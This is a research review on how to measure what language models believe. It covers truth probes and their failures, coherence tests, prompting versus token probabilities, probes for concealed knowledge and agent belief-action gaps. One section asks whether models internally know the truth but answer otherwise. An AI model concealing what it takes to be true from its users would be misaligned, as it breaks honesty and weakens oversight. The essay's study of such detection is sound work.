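*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that the available methods fail to measure a model's beliefs, if it has any. Asking the model is unreliable because it only has to produce a reasonable reply and need not use any internal record of what it takes to be true. Rewording the prompt doesn't solve this, because the model can base its answer on anything in the new prompt too.

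They tested two kinds of probe, both small classifiers that read a network's activations, on LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. One kind, from Azaria and Mitchell, learns from statements labelled true or false. After training on other subjects, it classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent.

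The other kind, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It gives a probability p to a statement and q to its negation, and training minimises the average of

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. On LLaMA 30B, these probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for statements with one, so it had learned to detect the word "not".

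This loss also can't recover degrees of belief. If the model's own probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, a probe that output them would have a loss of 0.16, while one that output 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001.

A better probe might pass both tests, but two of their arguments would still apply. The first is that a probe can be coherent without measuring truth. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both add up to 1, so a probe that measures "true and commonly believed" can be perfectly coherent. This is a particular worry with models trained on what people write.

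The other argument is that a number derived from a model may be accurate without being the model's belief. Suppose someone makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, the outputs of a probe trained to predict labels, or log-probabilities that an evaluator has corrected using known answers, may depend on the model without being its beliefs or affecting what it does.

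Levinstein and Herrmann reject the stronger claim that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. An investor may care only about profit, but accurate beliefs about companies help her earn it. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. In their view, whether a model tracks the truth is largely an empirical question.

### Does a claim agree with its negation?

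The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose that, in separate prompts, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.80 after "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.35 after "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The total is 1.15. Someone who bet at these prices would pay $1.15 for two tickets, one worth a dollar if the claim is true and the other worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so this person would lose 15 cents either way.

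To test whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, the evaluator must ask about each one separately. If the evaluator asks once and divides the probabilities of "True" and "False" by their total, the results add up to 1 whatever the model believes. Comparing how likely the model is to write each sentence doesn't work either, because people leave many true things unwritten, such as the fact that bananas are yellow.

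The sum could exceed 1 because of a preference for the word "True". In the example, the odds of "True" are 4 for the claim and 0.54 for the negation. If the preference multiplies both odds by the same factor, that factor is √(4 × 0.54) = 1.47, and the corrected probability of the claim is 0.73. The PriDe method applies the same reasoning to option letters. But for any single claim, some factor makes the two probabilities sum to 1, so the correction is evidence of one underlying probability only if roughly the same factor works for many claims.

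The law of total probability allows a more demanding test. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.4, and gives a match a 0.5 chance of being called off if it rains and 0.05 if it doesn't. The overall chance should then be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

If a model says 0.35 when asked directly but its other judgements imply a different probability, its judgements conflict. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models for this kind of conflict, using unstated facts that the models had to infer from the context. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and unrelated to reasoning length. It was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong, so an evaluator can use it as a warning even without knowing the right answer.

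A model can pass such tests on every pair of claims and still have probabilities that don't all fit together, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives each of three claims a probability of 0.5 and, for every pair, gives a probability of 1 to exactly one of the two being true. Each pair is coherent, but no single distribution fits all three pairs, because at least two of the three claims must be both true or both false.

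### Direct probabilities and questions about them

An evaluator can also check whether different readouts of the same thing agree. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities that models give to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about the same words and sentences. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all without examples in the prompt.

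In one experiment, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles. Another used 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The researchers either compared the probabilities the models gave the two endings or asked the models which word was more likely to come next. In two further experiments, on grammar, the researchers compared the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, asked the models whether each was a good sentence of English, or showed them both and asked which was better.

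The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Models that did better than chance at judging grammar were more accurate when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. The answers also agreed less with the direct probabilities when the question was less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the direct probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as its performance. Linguists use these terms to distinguish what people know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion.

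Wagner and Abend argue that completing a text and answering a question are different tasks, which is a good objection to Hu and Levy's statement that a perfect model would give both prompts identical distributions. The difference explains some of the weak agreement, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the best answer no longer shows how likely each ending is. It explains the lower accuracy less well. If "arrow" is the more likely ending, it is also the best answer to the question, so a perfect model would rank it first in both tasks.

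Three of the experiment's four tasks concern plausibility and grammar, where patterns in text are close to what the researchers wanted to measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show that direct probabilities are better measures of belief about the world.

### Internal states and answers

If a model's answer is wrong but a probe of its activations gives the right one, the model might know the truth and write something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked for such cases in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

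They trained a linear probe on the last layer to tell right answers from wrong ones, using three sets of questions. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions (here with two options), and CREAK contains true and false statements. The accuracies for GPT-J were:

| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
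| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements arose when the probe or the answer was uncertain. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right while the answer was confidently wrong. The answer probabilities there were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the results.

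The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration, which is unsurprising because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the model on none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions, its answers were 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

Averaging the model's answer probability with the probe's helps because each does well on questions where the other is unsure. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model has one belief per question and that the two methods measure it with different amounts of noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that the answers and the probe rely partly on different routes through the network. Their results give little support to the idea that these models knew the truth and concealed it.

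### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder test the interpretationist idea directly. They ask whether one number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts the rest. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given health survey data
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the killer among them
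- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or vote a player out. Twelve of these formed four sets of three. Within each set, the prompts described the same choice as a probability threshold, as a bet and as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error.

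A bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to raising an alarm if missing a real event is twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that assigns the event a probability of 0.4 should therefore take the bet and raise the alarm.

The statistical model gives each case a number z between 0 and 1. For each decision, it assumes that

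log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b greater than 0

The same a and b apply to every case, so only z can explain why the language model acts in one case and not in another. The statistical model sets the scale of z by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

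For the most capable of the nine language models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent) and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. The predictions were generally better for more capable models, from Gemma 3 4B up to GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them.

This first test can miss inconsistencies. If a language model gives 0.4 but accepts a bet only above 0.6, the fitted a and b would compensate for the mismatch. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder fixed each threshold at the value the prompt implied and predicted decisions in a description or domain that they hadn't used for fitting. Predictions for the best models remained accurate, explaining roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, but those for weaker models became much worse. Weaker models often required a higher probability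 to act when the choice was a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest model.

A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. In the best models it provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance.

The inferred number also depends on the reasoning a model has just written. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 begin reasoning about a case in several ways, then sampled several probabilities after each beginning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the beginnings. A belief in this sense therefore depends on both the model and the text in its context.

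These results support describing capable models as having degrees of belief, at least for one-off decisions on yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that this is belief. A program that calculated kidney risk from a formula and compared it with the stated threshold would also pass the tests on the kidney cases.

The evidence for log-probabilities is indirect, because Smolin and Wilder sampled every answer at temperature 1 and did not use token probabilities. An evaluator could add the log-probability of "Yes" as a seventeenth output and test how well it predicts the model's decisions. If it predicted them much worse than the stated percentage did, it would be a poor measure of whatever guides the model's choices, even if it was well calibrated.

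### When reports and actions diverge

Agents provide another test of use, because they have to act on what they appear to know. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, move through a small text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

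The researchers separately asked the model about its surroundings, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. Three selected cases cannot show how often this happens.

In a larger analysis, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction and asked it about the current state of the maze. The preferred direction changed 682 times, but any of the six reports about the maze changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases (2.1 per cent). When the preference moved from a good direction to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases, so the model often made a worse choice without reporting anything false. Adding the reports to a statistical model still modestly improved its predictions of when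 a good choice was about to turn bad.

Okcu and colleagues also define a belief-action gap, but they calculate it from probes of the activations, not from the model's reports. The gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the model took, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose that going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0 in one place, and that the values are reversed in another. If the decoded belief gives a 0.7 chance that the model is in the first place and a 0.3 chance that it is in the second, going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3. If the model goes right, the gap is 0.4.

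Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded belief about the maze became less certain after reasoning, so greater certainty doesn't explain the smaller gap. These figures are uncertain because the researchers inferred the values behind them from the model's own choices, and those values predicted only 45 per cent of new choices after reasoning and 29 per cent before it. Guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. A large gap could therefore mean that the model ignored its belief or that the researchers misjudged what it was trying to do.

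The written reasoning had a clearer effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined one maze position with reasoning that the model had written at another, the forced choice mostly followed the reasoning. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that the reasoning had originally led to, and less than 0.17 to the direction it had chosen at the actual position. The text the model has just written thus largely decides the action, and an evaluator who reads a belief about the maze in a separate prompt may miss this.

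### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two people can give the same probability and hold it with very different firmness. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, so that every bias was equally likely, each predicts heads with probability

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

This gives 2/4 and 21/42, both 0.5. One more head moves the first prediction to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second to 22/43, or 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it is worth, which for an ideal observer is the number already seen.

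Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs should change over time. Li and colleagues measure this by adding m new tosses to the prompt and fitting

new prediction = c + a × (share of heads in old evidence) + S × (share of heads in new evidence)

The weight is then m × a/S. An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so a/S = 4 and the weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

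The researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed every toss in order (a record), and others gave only the totals (a summary). For a coin with a fixed bias, both provide the same evidence because the order doesn't matter. The researchers then measured each model's prediction in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next token in the sequence. The estimate is the model's answer to a question, such as how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses.

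In the smaller models, the continuation and the estimate responded to different evidence. A slope of 1 means that the prediction fully follows the share of heads in the prompt, and a slope of 0 means that the share has no effect. With a record of 64 tosses, the continuation in Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.74, but the estimate had a slope of only 0.02. When a source in the prompt stated the probability of heads instead, the continuation had a slope of 0.01, while the smaller models' estimates followed the statement closely. An evaluator who read only one of the two would conclude that the model had ignored evidence that in fact affected the other.

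The larger models were more consistent. The estimate followed a record with a slope of 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B.

**User turn and assistant turn.** The results also depended on whether Li and colleagues put the words "Next outcome:" at the end of the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions followed the record of tosses when the words were in the user's turn. Qwen3-8B's did so only in the assistant's turn, with a slope of 0.45. Qwen3-32B's followed the record weakly in both places, with slopes of 0.10 and 0.24. Qwen3.8-27B tended to end the user's turn instead of predicting a toss, so its probabilities there were unusable. In both positions, Gemma-3-12B gave heads a lower probability after new tosses with more heads, but it responded correctly when the researchers wrote the tosses as a bare string of zeros and ones. No single placement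 is right for every model, so an evaluator should check that a readout responds to obvious evidence before treating it as a belief.

**Records and summaries.** For estimates read in the assistant's turn, these are some of the weights that the models gave to 64 observations. An ideal observer would have 64 in every cell:

| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses: record | Summary | Chance of heads on next toss: record | Summary |
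|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights depend on the form of the evidence and on the question, and the largest model is no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also took records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. In Qwen3-32B it moved about as far after one as after the other, but only for the question about the next toss.

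The problem largely disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Both forms of the evidence then had a weight of 58 to 67 observations. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the mistaken count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

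Li and colleagues propose that these models recompute how much evidence supports a prediction from the prompt each time they answer, rather than storing it. To test this, the researchers edited the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they predicted what they would have predicted after a different record of tosses. The change survived a neutral passage about a library, but after 16 new tosses at most 12 per cent of it remained in one model and 24 per cent in the other, while a real record kept over 40 per cent of its effect. This fits the explanation, because the prompt contained no text from which the models could recompute the edited prediction. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept the edited prediction about as well as a real one. Its design also differs, in that most layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens.

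The proposal also limits what can be concluded from Smolin and Wilder's result, because one number can predict all of a model's current decisions without predicting how much new evidence would change them. Li and colleagues note that their smaller models have at best one such number for each readout.

All these experiments use a coin whose tosses are listed in the prompt. A model's probability for "Canberra" comes mostly from training, so the prompt may contain no evidence to reread, and the probability could respond differently to new evidence. An evaluator can test this in a similar way, by adding statements for and against the answer and recording how far the log-probability moves. A probability that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after one unsupported sentence from a stranger reflects a much weaker commitment than one that falls only to 0.85, even if both are equally well calibrated when the prompt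 contains only the question.
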